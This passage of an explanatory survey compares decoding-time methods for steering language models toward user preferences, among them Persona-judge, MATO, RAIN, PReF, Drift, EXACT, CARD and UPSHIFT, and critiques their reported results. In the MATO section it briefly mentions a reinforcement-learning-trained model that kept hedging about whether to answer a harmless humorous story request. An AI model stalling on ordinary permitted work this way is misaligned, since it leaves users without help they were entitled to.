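This holds for any $p$ and $q$. The chance of proposing and keeping a token is $q \cdot \min(1, p/q)$, which is the smaller of $p$ and $q$. The replacement step then adds the remaining probability, bringing the total to $p$. Even a draft model that guessed at random would therefore change only the speed of generation, not the distribution of answers. Leviathan and colleagues made sampling from an 11-billion-parameter translation model 2.6 times as fast, and greedy decoding 3.4 times as fast, by using a draft model with 77 million parameters.

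### Two preferences, one model

Persona-judge uses the same base model as draft and target but gives each copy a different preference prompt, such as one asking for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In each round, the draft writes up to four tokens, the program applies the acceptance test to them with the target's probabilities as $p$, and the two copies then swap roles. Since both copies are the same size, the original gain in speed disappears, and the test only combines the preferences.

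In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeat the proof from speculative decoding and conclude that the tokens follow $p$, the judge's distribution. Speculative decoding is designed to achieve this, but for Persona-judge it means that, with fixed roles and sampling, the draft's preference does not affect the distribution of answers. A helpful draft with a harmless judge would produce the same distribution of answers as the model prompted for harmlessness alone. This conflicts with their description of the judge as cross-validating the draft's tokens, which suggests that a token has to satisfy both preferences.

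Any blending must therefore come from the swap. In each round the tokens follow that round's judge, so the text passes back and forth between two ordinary prompted models. The draft affects only the moment of the handover, because a rejection ends the round early. If $\rho$ is the chance of keeping a proposal and $n$ the number of proposals, Leviathan and colleagues show that a round produces on average

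$$\frac{1-\rho^{\,n+1}}{1-\rho}$$

tokens, provided that $\rho$ stays the same throughout. With $\rho = 0.6$ and $n = 4$ this is 2.3 tokens. At any given point in the text $\rho$ is the same whichever copy is the judge, so neither preference gets longer turns by design.

If each copy in the example is equally likely to be the judge, the chances of A, B and C are the averages 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. MOD multiplies probabilities instead, which favours tokens that suit both preferences, while averaging also lets through tokens that suit only one. For example, a token with a probability of 0.4 under one prompt and 0.0004 under the other has an average of about 0.2, but a geometric mean of about 0.013 before rescaling.

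Alternating between the two judges may do no harm when both preferences concern style, since each copy continues from what the other has just written. It is poorly suited to harmlessness, because while the helpful copy is the judge, the request for harmlessness affects the tokens only through the text already written.

Some methods let the draft influence the final probabilities. Leviathan and colleagues describe "lenience", which multiplies $q$ by a number $l$ below 1 before the comparison. With $l = 0.5$, the chance of keeping A doubles to two thirds. If the replacement rule stays the same, the final probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, even though the roles are fixed. No token's final probability can exceed $p/l$, so the judge's preference still limits the draft's influence. *Beyond the Target* (2026) goes further and trains an arbitrator that decides, at each disagreement, whether to keep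 the draft's token. Persona-judge has neither a lenience setting nor an arbitrator. *SpecSteer* (2026) also uses drafting for personalisation, with a small model that holds the user's private history as the draft.

### What greedy decoding changes

The proof assumes that the program draws its proposals at random from $q$. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used "greedy decoding with top-k candidates", a description that fits more than one procedure.

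*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) describes strictly greedy speculative decoding, in which the draft proposes its most likely token and the program keeps it only if it is also the judge's most likely token. Otherwise, the program uses the judge's most likely token instead. In the example, the draft would always propose A and the program would always write B. The result is the judge's own greedy answer, so with fixed roles the draft again does not affect the output.

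A program could also propose the draft's favourite and then apply the original random test. This breaks the guarantee. The draft proposes A every time, the program keeps it a third of the time, and B and C share the rest, so each token ends up with a probability of one third. A has risen from the judge's 0.2, and B, the judge's favourite, has fallen from 0.5. Here the draft's preference does affect the text, but as a side effect of mixing two procedures. (C has gained slightly as well, although it was the draft's least likely token.)

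Sharma also analyses relaxed rules that deliberately accept the draft's choice. One keeps a proposed token if its probability under the judge exceeds a set fraction of the top token's. Token A has 40% of token B's probability, so it would pass at a fraction of 0.3 and fail at 0.5. Such a rule would be much closer to the idea of a judge that accepts the draft's choices within limits.

### Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

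Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on the 50 P-Soups prompts, with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Chen and colleagues used for PAD. ArmoRM and a second pair of reward models scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the unsteered model's. Aligner, one of the baselines, is a trained model that corrects finished answers.

| Method | Helpful (ArmoRM) | Helpful (second model) | Harmless (ArmoRM) | Harmless (second model) | Average | GPT-4 win rate, helpful | GPT-4 win rate, harmless |
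|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.87 | – | – |
| MOD | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 60% | 84% |
| Aligner | 0.67 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 72% | 70% |
| Persona-judge, fixed roles | 0.59 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 80% | 88% |
| Persona-judge | 0.63 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 84% | 98% |

The average of 0.93 is the highest in the paper, which also covers eight other methods. PAD is not among them, although Persona-judge's two lead authors had worked on it. Almost all of the gain over the unsteered model comes from the second helpfulness model's score, which rose by 0.23. None of the other three scores moved by more than 0.02. Where other methods beat Persona-judge on HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model used for the evaluation may give longer answers higher scores. The same bias could have helped Persona-judge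 here.

GPT-4's verdicts are stronger evidence that the answers improved. They don't show that the draft and judge caused the improvement, because the table has no row for a plain preference prompt. If the proof applies to the fixed-role version, that version is just the model with one preference prompt, and it already wins 80% and 88% of comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of tokens that the draft proposes in each round:

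| Tokens proposed | Helpful (second model) | Average of the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.126 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.823 |
| 3 | 1.126 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 1.294 | 0.933 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.835 |
| 6 | 1.094 | 0.885 |

The scores show no trend across the six settings. Two are below the unsteered model's 0.87, and the mean of all six is also 0.87. The main results use the four-token setting, so the headline figure is the best of six tries on the same prompts.

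The average reward score goes up and down as drafts get longer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that longer drafts don't help because rejections come early, but that would explain a plateau rather than these swings. With an acceptance rate of 0.6, going from four proposed tokens to five lengthens the average round only from 2.31 tokens to 2.38. So small a change seems unlikely to lower the average score from 0.933 to 0.835, a drop larger than the whole gain over the unsteered model. Noise is a more likely explanation, and if it is the cause, these scores are too unstable to show that Persona-judge improves on the unsteered model.

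### Against a plain prompt

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues did compare Persona-judge with the plain prompt. They steered nine base models towards nine preferences, and GPT-4 compared each answer with one from the same model given the same preferences in its prompt. GPT-4's instructions named the preference to grade, unlike the sample instructions in the PAD paper. The table gives Persona-judge's average win rate over all nine preferences and its win rate for "correct", its weakest preference.

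| Base model | All nine, P-Soups | All nine, HelpSteer2 | Correct, P-Soups | Correct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78% | 73% | 44% | 63% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 68% | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 80% | 60% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 73% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 79% | 68% | 47% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 89% | 75% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on examples | 72% | 76% | 40% | 59% |
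| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | 73% | 72% | 54% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 79% | 64% | 58% |

Of the 162 individual win rates, 152 are above 50%, one is exactly 50% and nine are below. Five of those nine are for "correct", three for "helpful" and one for "creative". With 50 prompts the standard error is about seven points, so any one of these losses could be due to chance, but "correct" is consistently weak, averaging 63% against 87% for "harmless". GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so if ties count as non-wins, a rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the plain prompt won more often.

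The win rates give little support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that larger models understand the preferences better. On P-Soups, the Qwen model with half a billion parameters does as well as the one with 3 billion, and better than both 8-billion-parameter Llamas.

The acceptance test does too little to explain why Persona-judge wins so often. One possible explanation is that a model neglects some of its instructions when a single prompt lists them all, whereas Persona-judge divides the preferences between two prompts and uses each in turn. If that is the reason, a much simpler program would do about as well by writing a few tokens with one prompt and then a few with the other, with no draft or judge. The proof implies that, under random sampling, such a program would differ from Persona-judge only in when it switches prompts. The paper doesn't test this.

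Dividing preferences between two prompts also only partly helps a user who has many. With three or more preferences, at least one prompt has to hold more than one, and Zhang and colleagues call their way of combining them basic. They also acknowledge that the method's performance fluctuates and that more complex preferences remain hard to interpret. The user cannot give one preference more weight than another, because the two copies take turns.

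### An earlier method: evaluating and rewinding

The judge in Persona-judge supplies next-token probabilities rather than an explicit evaluation of the text. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does have the model evaluate its own text.

The base model writes several short candidate continuations. The program then gives the model the text so far with one candidate attached, along with a multiple-choice question on whether the response is harmful or harmless. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The program repeats the question with the options swapped, in case the model tends to pick the label A, and averages the two scores. Each score also changes the value of the earlier pieces of text that led to the candidate. If "To rob a bank" gets −1, the value of "To rob" falls too.

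The program then rewinds to the last settled point and searches again. It favours continuations that scored well, that the model assigns a high probability, or that it has tried less often. When the search ends, the program adds the continuation it tried most often to the answer and moves on. Unlike a rejected token in Persona-judge, a continuation with a low score becomes less likely to appear.

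On a set of sensitive questions, RAIN raised the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmless from 82% to 97% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, with no loss of helpfulness. When the same model instead chose the best of 500 complete answers, the share reached only 88%. In a test with ten human evaluators, RAIN raised the share from 89.5% to 96.6% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method needs no training, but it uses an existing text-similarity model and takes about four times as long as ordinary generation.

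RAIN's gains depended on how well the model could judge harmfulness. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's judgments matched GPT-4's only 52% of the time, close to chance, and RAIN raised its share of harmless answers by only five percentage points. The match was 81% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 98% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These models date from 2023, and current ones are presumably much better at judging.

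RAIN's evaluation question can be about something other than harm. When Li and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write film reviews with a positive tone, the share of positive reviews rose from 62% to 82%. A positive tone is closer to a personal preference than harmlessness is, but it is still a single goal.

### MATO: several preferences at once

MATO, the 2026 method of Luo and colleagues, gives every preference its own run of the model and multiplies the results. At each token it forms the merged distribution

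$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi_{\text{all}}(a) \prod_k \pi_k(a)^{w_k^*}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the model with only preference $k$ in its prompt and $\pi_{\text{all}}$ is the model with all of them. The second factor favours tokens that suit every preference, and the first keeps the text coherent. The weights $w_k^*$ are the ones that shift towards neglected preferences as the answer develops. They come from imagining an opponent who chooses the weights so as to make the answer look as bad as possible, but pays a penalty for departing from the user's own weights:

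$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_k w_k L_k + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w^{\text{init}})$$

$L_k$ is again the running total of the log-ratio for preference $k$. A very large $\tau$ leaves the user's weights unchanged, and a very small one puts all the weight on the most neglected preference.

MATO then applies Amulet's update for 80 rounds, starting from $\pi'$. Amulet did badly in the same experiments, and the different settings explain much of why its update helps here. Luo and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. Because $\alpha$ is below $\lambda$, the contrast strength levels off at $\lambda/(\lambda-\alpha) = 2$. After 80 rounds it is about 1.9, compared with 5.9 under Amulet's defaults.

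The effective contrast strength is even lower because $\pi'$ is a product of two prompted distributions. If every prompt had the same effect, MATO would be equivalent to using a contrast strength of about 1.3 and then raising the resulting probabilities to roughly the third power. That contrast is fairly gentle, and the third power makes sampling conservative by favouring likely tokens over the improbable ones that cause problems when contrast is strong.

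The main test used 945 requests, each with four preferences drawn from a list of 107. The table shows GPT-4o's average score out of 5 and its score for the preference the answer served worst.

| Base model | Plain prompt: average | Plain prompt: worst | OPAD: average | OPAD: worst | MATO: average | MATO: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.78 | 1.64 | 2.97 | 1.80 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
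| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.07 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 1.88 | 3.23 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.97 | 2.96 | 4.03 | 3.10 | 4.08 | 3.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.19 | 3.23 | 4.28 | 3.39 | 4.30 | 3.42 |

MATO ranks first on all four models, though on three of them its average is within 0.05 of OPAD's. Its lead is usually larger on the worst-served preference, which fits the purpose of the changing weights. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the ranking is similar but MATO's lead is smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B with this judge, MATO and the plain prompt each satisfy all four preferences in 42% of answers.

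MATO's advantage is clearer in a separate check, in which GPT-4o rated how well the answers from Llama 3.1 8B handled the original request, ignoring the preferences. MATO scored 4.11, the plain prompt 4.06 and OPAD 3.58. OPAD evidently achieved some of its personalisation by doing the task less well.

The benefit also grows with the number of preferences:

| Preferences | Plain prompt | OPAD | MATO |
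|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

Luo and colleagues concede that a plain prompt may be the better choice with two to four preferences when speed matters. All the methods get worse as the number of preferences grows, and MATO with ten preferences scores about the same as a plain prompt with eight.

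Users can also set the balance between qualities themselves. Luo and colleagues varied the weights of helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Answers shifted unevenly between the two qualities when the weights were written into a plain prompt, and more steadily with MATO. Asked for a story about nuclear physics with 70% of the weight on humour, MATO wrote about a Dr. Atom who tries to power the neighbourhood by fusing breakfast cereal with uranium. A model trained with reinforcement learning for the same balance repeated that it wasn't sure it should answer.

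High scores don't always mean a good answer, since GPT-4o graded each preference without considering anything else. For example, one task was to write a sentence using the words "bench kid line ride sit". MATO's answer began by copying the list verbatim, then described children gathering around benches. GPT-4o gave it 5 out of 5 for familiarity with public spaces and 4 for vivid imagery.

The changing weights are based on the assumption that the running totals show which preference the answer has neglected. Luo and colleagues compared the totals with scores from GPT-4o and Claude and found that both ranked the preferences in the same order 66% to 72% of the time. This agreement is useful but far from exact, and totals for different preferences may not be comparable. A request for poetic language changes the probability of many words, whereas a request for accuracy may change very few, so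 an accurate answer can appear to neglect accuracy.

The totals also grow as the answer gets longer. At the paper's setting of $\tau = 1$, a gap of 3 between two equally weighted preferences already shifts the weights to 95% and 5%, and an imbalance in the opening sentences can keep skewing the weights long after later text has corrected it. In a test on 100 requests with the smallest model, using a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88 and the score for the worst-served preference from 1.87 to 1.90.

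## Inferring a preference from a person's past choices

Persona-judge, MATO and the methods that amplify a prompt all start from a preference stated in words. Many users never state one. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research going back to 1977 to argue that most people struggle to articulate complex preferences. But users leave a record of their behaviour when they pick one answer over another or ask the model to change something.

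### A few weights per person

PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world chose between chatbot answers, has only about 20 comparisons per person, far too few to train a personal reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, therefore learn almost everything from other users. Their method, PReF, gives user $u$ the reward

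$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

PAD uses the same formula but gets the weights from a description of the preference, whereas PReF infers them from the person's choices. All users share the network that produces the features $\phi$, and only the short list of weights $w_u$ is specific to each user.

PReF learns the features from users' recorded choices, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each cell records which answer that user preferred. If tastes vary along only a few dimensions, two much smaller tables can approximately reproduce the large one. One holds the users' weights, and the other holds the differences in features between the answers in each pair. PReF gets a first version of both from a standard matrix factorisation, then adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

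Nobody names the features in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate possible labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", from the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature. The features are not unique, since doubling one and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction. With 40 comparisons per user, using more than six features improved predictions only slightly.

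The method needs several users to judge the same pairs. PRISM lacks that overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants and generate the missing judgments, about 50 per prompt.

### How a few answers narrow the weights

Suppose the features are brevity and humour and, for simplicity, that a new user is one of four types. Someone with a weight of 2 on brevity and 0 on humour has an 88% chance of picking an answer that scores 1 higher on brevity. The chance is 12% for someone with a weight of −2 on brevity and 50% for someone who cares only about humour. The table shows how probable each type is after each choice.

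| The user picks | Likes short (2, 0) | Likes long (−2, 0) | Likes funny (0, 2) | Likes serious (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| the shorter of two equally funny answers | 44% | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| the more serious of two equally long answers | 44% | 6% | 6% | 44% |
| a short, funny answer over a long, serious one | 78% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The last question is useful because the two leading types would answer it differently. A choice between a short, serious answer and a long, funny one would not have changed the odds between them, because both types prefer the first. PReF therefore asks about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from the person's earlier choices. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

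In the first row, the four types' weights average to zero, so every answer has the same expected reward and there is no basis for favouring one for a new user. The shared features are already available, but they can't rank answers without the user's weights. Real weights can take any value, so PReF fits them by logistic regression, with a penalty that keeps them near zero until the user has made enough choices.

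### VPL and PAL

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fitting step with a second network, the encoder. The encoder takes a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a list of numbers $z$ that summarises the user, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, $r(x,y,z)$, so the user's taste does not have to enter as a weighted sum. During training, the encoder is given some of a user's choices and the reward model has to predict others by the same user. After training, a new user's comparisons need only one pass through the encoder.

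The method, VPL, predicted the choices of two simulated users with opposed tastes better than an ordinary reward model did. One user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed. The ordinary model predicted 50% of the choices correctly and VPL 75%. With four such users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

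Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, borrow the ideal-point model from psychology. Each answer is a point in a space, each person has an ideal point, and people tend to prefer the answer that lies nearer to it. PAL builds every ideal point from $K$ prototypes that all users share:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, p_k, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1$$

If one prototype represents a taste for terse expert answers and another a taste for chatty ones, a user might be 70% the first and 30% the second. For a new user without any data, PAL can use the average of earlier users. Because a mixture always lies between the prototypes, PAL can't represent someone whose taste is more extreme than all of them. Adding prototypes widens the range, but a new user then has to make more comparisons.

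### How much the weights help

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalised version of it. The volunteers didn't know anything had changed. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

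This is unusually good evidence, because the people whose tastes the method inferred also judged the results. But the experiment didn't control for the effect of rewriting in general, so some of the 67% may come from changes that most people would like. Testing answers rewritten with another volunteer's weights would have shown how much.

PRISM's participants also wrote their own instructions for a chatbot, so PReF can be compared with preference prompting. Answers based on those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. However, a language model judged the answers in this comparison, and language models had also supplied most of the choices, which probably favours PReF over instructions that real people wrote.

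PReF did less well in a later comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on simulated users with very diverse tastes. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer.

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.3% | 90.5% |
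| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF clearly improves on the shared reward model for users it has trained on, but loses 13 points on new ones. Lee and colleagues' method, VRF, avoids that drop. It compares a new user's few choices with taste profiles learned from the whole population and sets the weights accordingly, so even one choice can suggest a common pattern. It also tracks how uncertain each user's profile is.

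On new users in PRISM, the differences nearly disappear. The shared reward model predicted 60.2% of choices, VPL 58.8%, PAL 60.8% and VRF 61.6%.

Chen, Rege and colleagues suggest that personal weights can add so little partly because researchers often filter out disagreement, as happened with HelpSteer2. The researchers who collected a widely used set of summary comparisons kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. On those summaries, PAL's accuracy was 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. For PRISM, the more important reason is probably that each participant provided little data, an average of only 5.7 conversations by Lee and colleagues' count.

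### Drift: named attributes instead of trained features

PReF, VPL and PAL need many other people's choices before they can learn anything about one user, but Drift does not. Its features are named attributes, such as "concise" or "emotional". A small language model scores past answers on each attribute, using the same log-ratio that Context Steering and Amulet amplify. For "emotional", the ratio compares the instruction "You are an emotional AI assistant" with "You are an AI assistant". Adding an attribute therefore requires only a new prompt, and Kim and colleagues used 41 attributes.

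All that remains is to find the user's weights. For each comparison, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's score on an attribute from the preferred answer's score. It adds up these differences over all comparisons and scales the totals so that the list of weights has length 1:

$$p_i = \frac{D_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k D_k^2}}, \qquad D_i = \sum_{j} \left[ \log\frac{\pi(y_w^j \mid x^j, s_i)}{\pi(y_w^j \mid x^j, s_0)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l^j \mid x^j, s_i)}{\pi(y_l^j \mid x^j, s_0)} \right]$$

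Here $s_0$ is the plain instruction, $s_i$ the one that names attribute $i$, and $y_w^j$ and $y_l^j$ are the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $j$. With two attributes and three comparisons, the calculation might look like this:

| | Concise | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Comparison 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Comparison 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.6 |

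Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the Bradley-Terry model, but it is cruder than a Bradley-Terry fit. The weight vector always has length 1, so a user who chose at random gets weights as large as someone who always chose the shorter answer. The rule also counts overlapping attributes twice. If the same answers score well on "concise" and "direct", both attributes get a high weight, whereas PReF's regression would divide the weight between them.

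The simple rule may still be sensible when data is scarce. Kim and colleagues found logistic regression unstable, but their version labelled each answer separately as good or bad instead of comparing the two answers in a pair, so the result isn't evidence against PReF's regression.

To generate text, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. It adds up their effects as Context Steering does for several contexts, with $p_i/\beta$ as the strength of each. Drift computes the effects from the small model's logits and applies them to the base model's logits, so the two models must share a tokenizer. Steering made the output less predictable, raising the average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend sampling only from the most likely tokens.

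### What Drift learned from 50 to 100 examples

Drift's main result is about 70% accuracy in predicting choices from 50 examples, which the paper illustrates with a single PRISM participant. Most of the data behind Drift is simulated. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 make thousands of choices as each of several invented personas. Small reward models trained on fewer than 500 of a persona's choices stayed below 60% accuracy. Drift did better with 50 examples than they did with 500, and its accuracy levelled off at about 100 examples. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a persona's full data exceeded 85%, so training a reward model is still more accurate when many choices are available.

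For the test on real people, Kim and colleagues picked six PRISM participants with more than 50 comparisons each and used 10 to 40 of each person's comparisons as examples. The trained reward models performed close to chance, while Drift still predicted well with 40 examples. Six people is a small sample, and these six had made far more choices than most participants.

A broad set of attributes mattered more than precise scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced their prompted attributes with HelpSteer2's five human-rated ones, accuracy fell. Even with only five prompted attributes, Drift was more accurate than with HelpSteer2's five, presumably because it could select the ones that suited the user.

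Named attributes also make the result easy to inspect. One PRISM participant reported using chatbots only to learn languages. For this person, Drift scored "concise" high and "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb" low.

In the generation test, each method used 100 of a persona's choices to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Drift's answers were preferred to the unsteered model's 63% of the time in GPT-based judging, compared with 54% for best-of-10, 52% for DPO and 50% for ARGS. The comparison favors Drift because 100 choices is very little training data for the other methods, and the reward models used by best-of-10 and ARGS barely worked. An early version of the paper said that Drift "significantly outperforms" standard RLHF methods, but in the version published in November 2025, Kim and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of those methods.

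No real person judged Drift's new answers. The paper offers only individual examples for PRISM, such as a participant who preferred answers about the American Civil War that acknowledged disagreement. Drift's answer opened by calling the topic sensitive and complex, but the printed excerpt doesn't present any opposing views. The unsteered model promised a neutral overview.

### When one person's preferences change with the topic

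Drift gives each user a single set of weights. One annotator in Yu and colleagues' data wanted a structured recipe but flowing study advice, and under Drift those choices would partly cancel out. Another preferred a neutral summary of a quarrel about wedding invitations but a fuller narrative of an insurance dispute.

Yu and colleagues' method, EXACT, therefore stores preferences by prompt. For each past comparison, it searches a list of 42 attributes, based on Drift's, for the three that most favour the preferred answer over the rejected one when added to the prompt. Testing every set of three would take 11,480 trials, so EXACT finds the best single attribute, then the best one to add to it, then the best third, which takes 123 trials.

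When a new request arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and appends that prompt's attributes to the request, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The base model then answers normally. EXACT is a form of preference prompting in which the attributes come from the person's past choices. Unlike Drift, it doesn't amplify the attributes' effect.

The table shows how well three approaches predicted the choices of PRISM participants. The simplest one puts the user's past choices straight into the prompt.

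| Base model | Past choices in the prompt | Drift | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 66.4% |

Drift scores well below the 70% reported in its own paper. It had less data, since each participant had about 20 comparisons and Yu and colleagues set aside a fifth of them for testing.

EXACT's lead is consistent, but the test is small. Each run covered ten participants with about four test comparisons each, or about 40 in total. Chance alone should move accuracy by seven or eight points between runs, so the paper's reported spread of about one point or less is hard to explain. On a second dataset, of choices between summaries, EXACT led by a similar margin with Llama, but with Qwen it scored slightly below a personal reward model.

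Two choices that suggest different preferences could also be noise, since people don't answer consistently. A version of EXACT that used one set of attributes for all of a user's prompts did worse with all three base models, which is better evidence that topic matters.

Matching by topic is rough when a user has few past prompts. One user had eight distinct past prompts, and EXACT matched all ten test prompts to just two of them. The preferred attributes were formal, concise and principled for one, and concise and emotional for the other. A new question with no close match still gets the attributes of the nearest past prompt.

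Gemini 3 Flash also judged new summaries written for each user, after being shown that user's past choices. It chose EXACT's summaries over the unsteered model's 72% to 78% of the time, and Drift's over the unsteered model's 66% to 69% of the time.

### Learning from a user's own writing

Someone who has never compared two answers may still have written reviews, headlines or posts. *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Drift's attribute list to build a style profile from such texts, then generates ten answers and keeps the one whose profile is closest to the user's. This needs no comparisons or training, but on a Llama 2 model it raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote, only from 0.314 to 0.316.

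*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups users whose past writing is similar and trains one LoRA adapter for each group. It then has the group's model perform each user's writing tasks, and treats the user's real text as preferred and the model's version as rejected. Both texts respond to the same task, so they should differ mostly in style.

From these pairs, CARD learns two matrices, $P$ and $U$, and a short vector $\lambda_u$ for each user. At each token it corrects the logits of the group's model:

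$$\tilde\ell = \ell_{\text{group}} + \beta\, U\big(P h \odot \lambda_u\big)$$

$P$ compresses the model's internal state $h$ into a few style dimensions, $\lambda_u$ scales each dimension for the user ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry), and $U$ turns the result into a change for each candidate token. The original weights stay fixed, but CARD is not training-free because the adapters, matrices and vectors must be trained.

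On news headlines, CARD raised ROUGE-1 from 0.146 to 0.218. PAD reached 0.158, and the best method that put past texts in the prompt reached 0.178. On longer texts about general topics, CARD raised the score only from 0.247 to 0.252. Most of the gain on headlines came from the personal vectors. Removing them lowered the score to 0.148, while removing the group adapters lowered it to 0.207.

Human evaluators rated the group adapters more favourably. In their ratings, the adapters alone improved on the unpersonalised model by 70% to 94%, depending on the task. But the evaluators also rated CARD's titles for scholarly papers 10.5% higher than the titles the papers' authors had written. If an author's own title is the standard for that author's taste, the evaluators were judging something else, perhaps general quality.

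*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tunes a copy of the model for each user, then amplifies the difference between the tuned and original models during decoding. This improved a related overlap score by an average of 10.57%, but it loses the advantage of not training for each person.

All these methods assume that people want to read what they would write. The assumption is reasonable for a tool that drafts a user's own reviews, but much less reasonable for an assistant, because someone who types short questions may want long answers.

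### UPSHIFT: from requests for changes to a steering direction

Requests such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation" reveal more directly what a user wants from an assistant. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering to extract a preference from such requests. A language model computes the next token by passing long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, through a series of layers. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to one layer's activations, which shifts the style or content of the output without changing any weights.

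UPSHIFT takes the activations $h_{s,0}$ from the model's first reply in conversation $s$ and the activations $h_{s,1}$ from a reply after the user's feedback. It averages the differences over the user's $S$ past conversations and adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the average to the activations $z$ when the model answers a new question:

$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}), \qquad \tilde z = z + \alpha\, v_u$$

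Averaging should remove whatever was specific to one conversation. Suppose one number measures brevity and another measures the subject, and three conversations change them by (1, 3), (1, −2) and (1, −1). The average is (1, 0), which keeps the recurring wish for brevity and drops the changes in subject. If the user asked for brevity in some conversations and detail in others, those wishes would cancel out too. A single direction therefore has the same weakness as Drift's single set of weights.

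Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues first checked that such a direction can carry a preference. They used PrefEval, a test in which the user mentions a preference and then, after a long stretch of unrelated dialogue, asks a question to which the preference applies. Steering raised the share of answers that respected the preference from 68.8% to 76.4% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The best steering strength was 0.05, and a slightly higher one did no better.

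In the main experiment, a language model simulated 40 people using their public LinkedIn profiles and held 60 conversations as each of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saw the same profiles, then compared steered and unsteered answers on ten new topics per person and clearly preferred the steered ones. The best setting raised the Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 on the smaller of two Qwen3 models and from 1342 to 1592 on the larger. Gaps of this size correspond to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

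These ratings may not reflect what the people behind the profiles would prefer. A LinkedIn profile lists jobs and education but doesn't show whether its owner likes tables or long derivations, so the simulated preferences are a language model's guesses.

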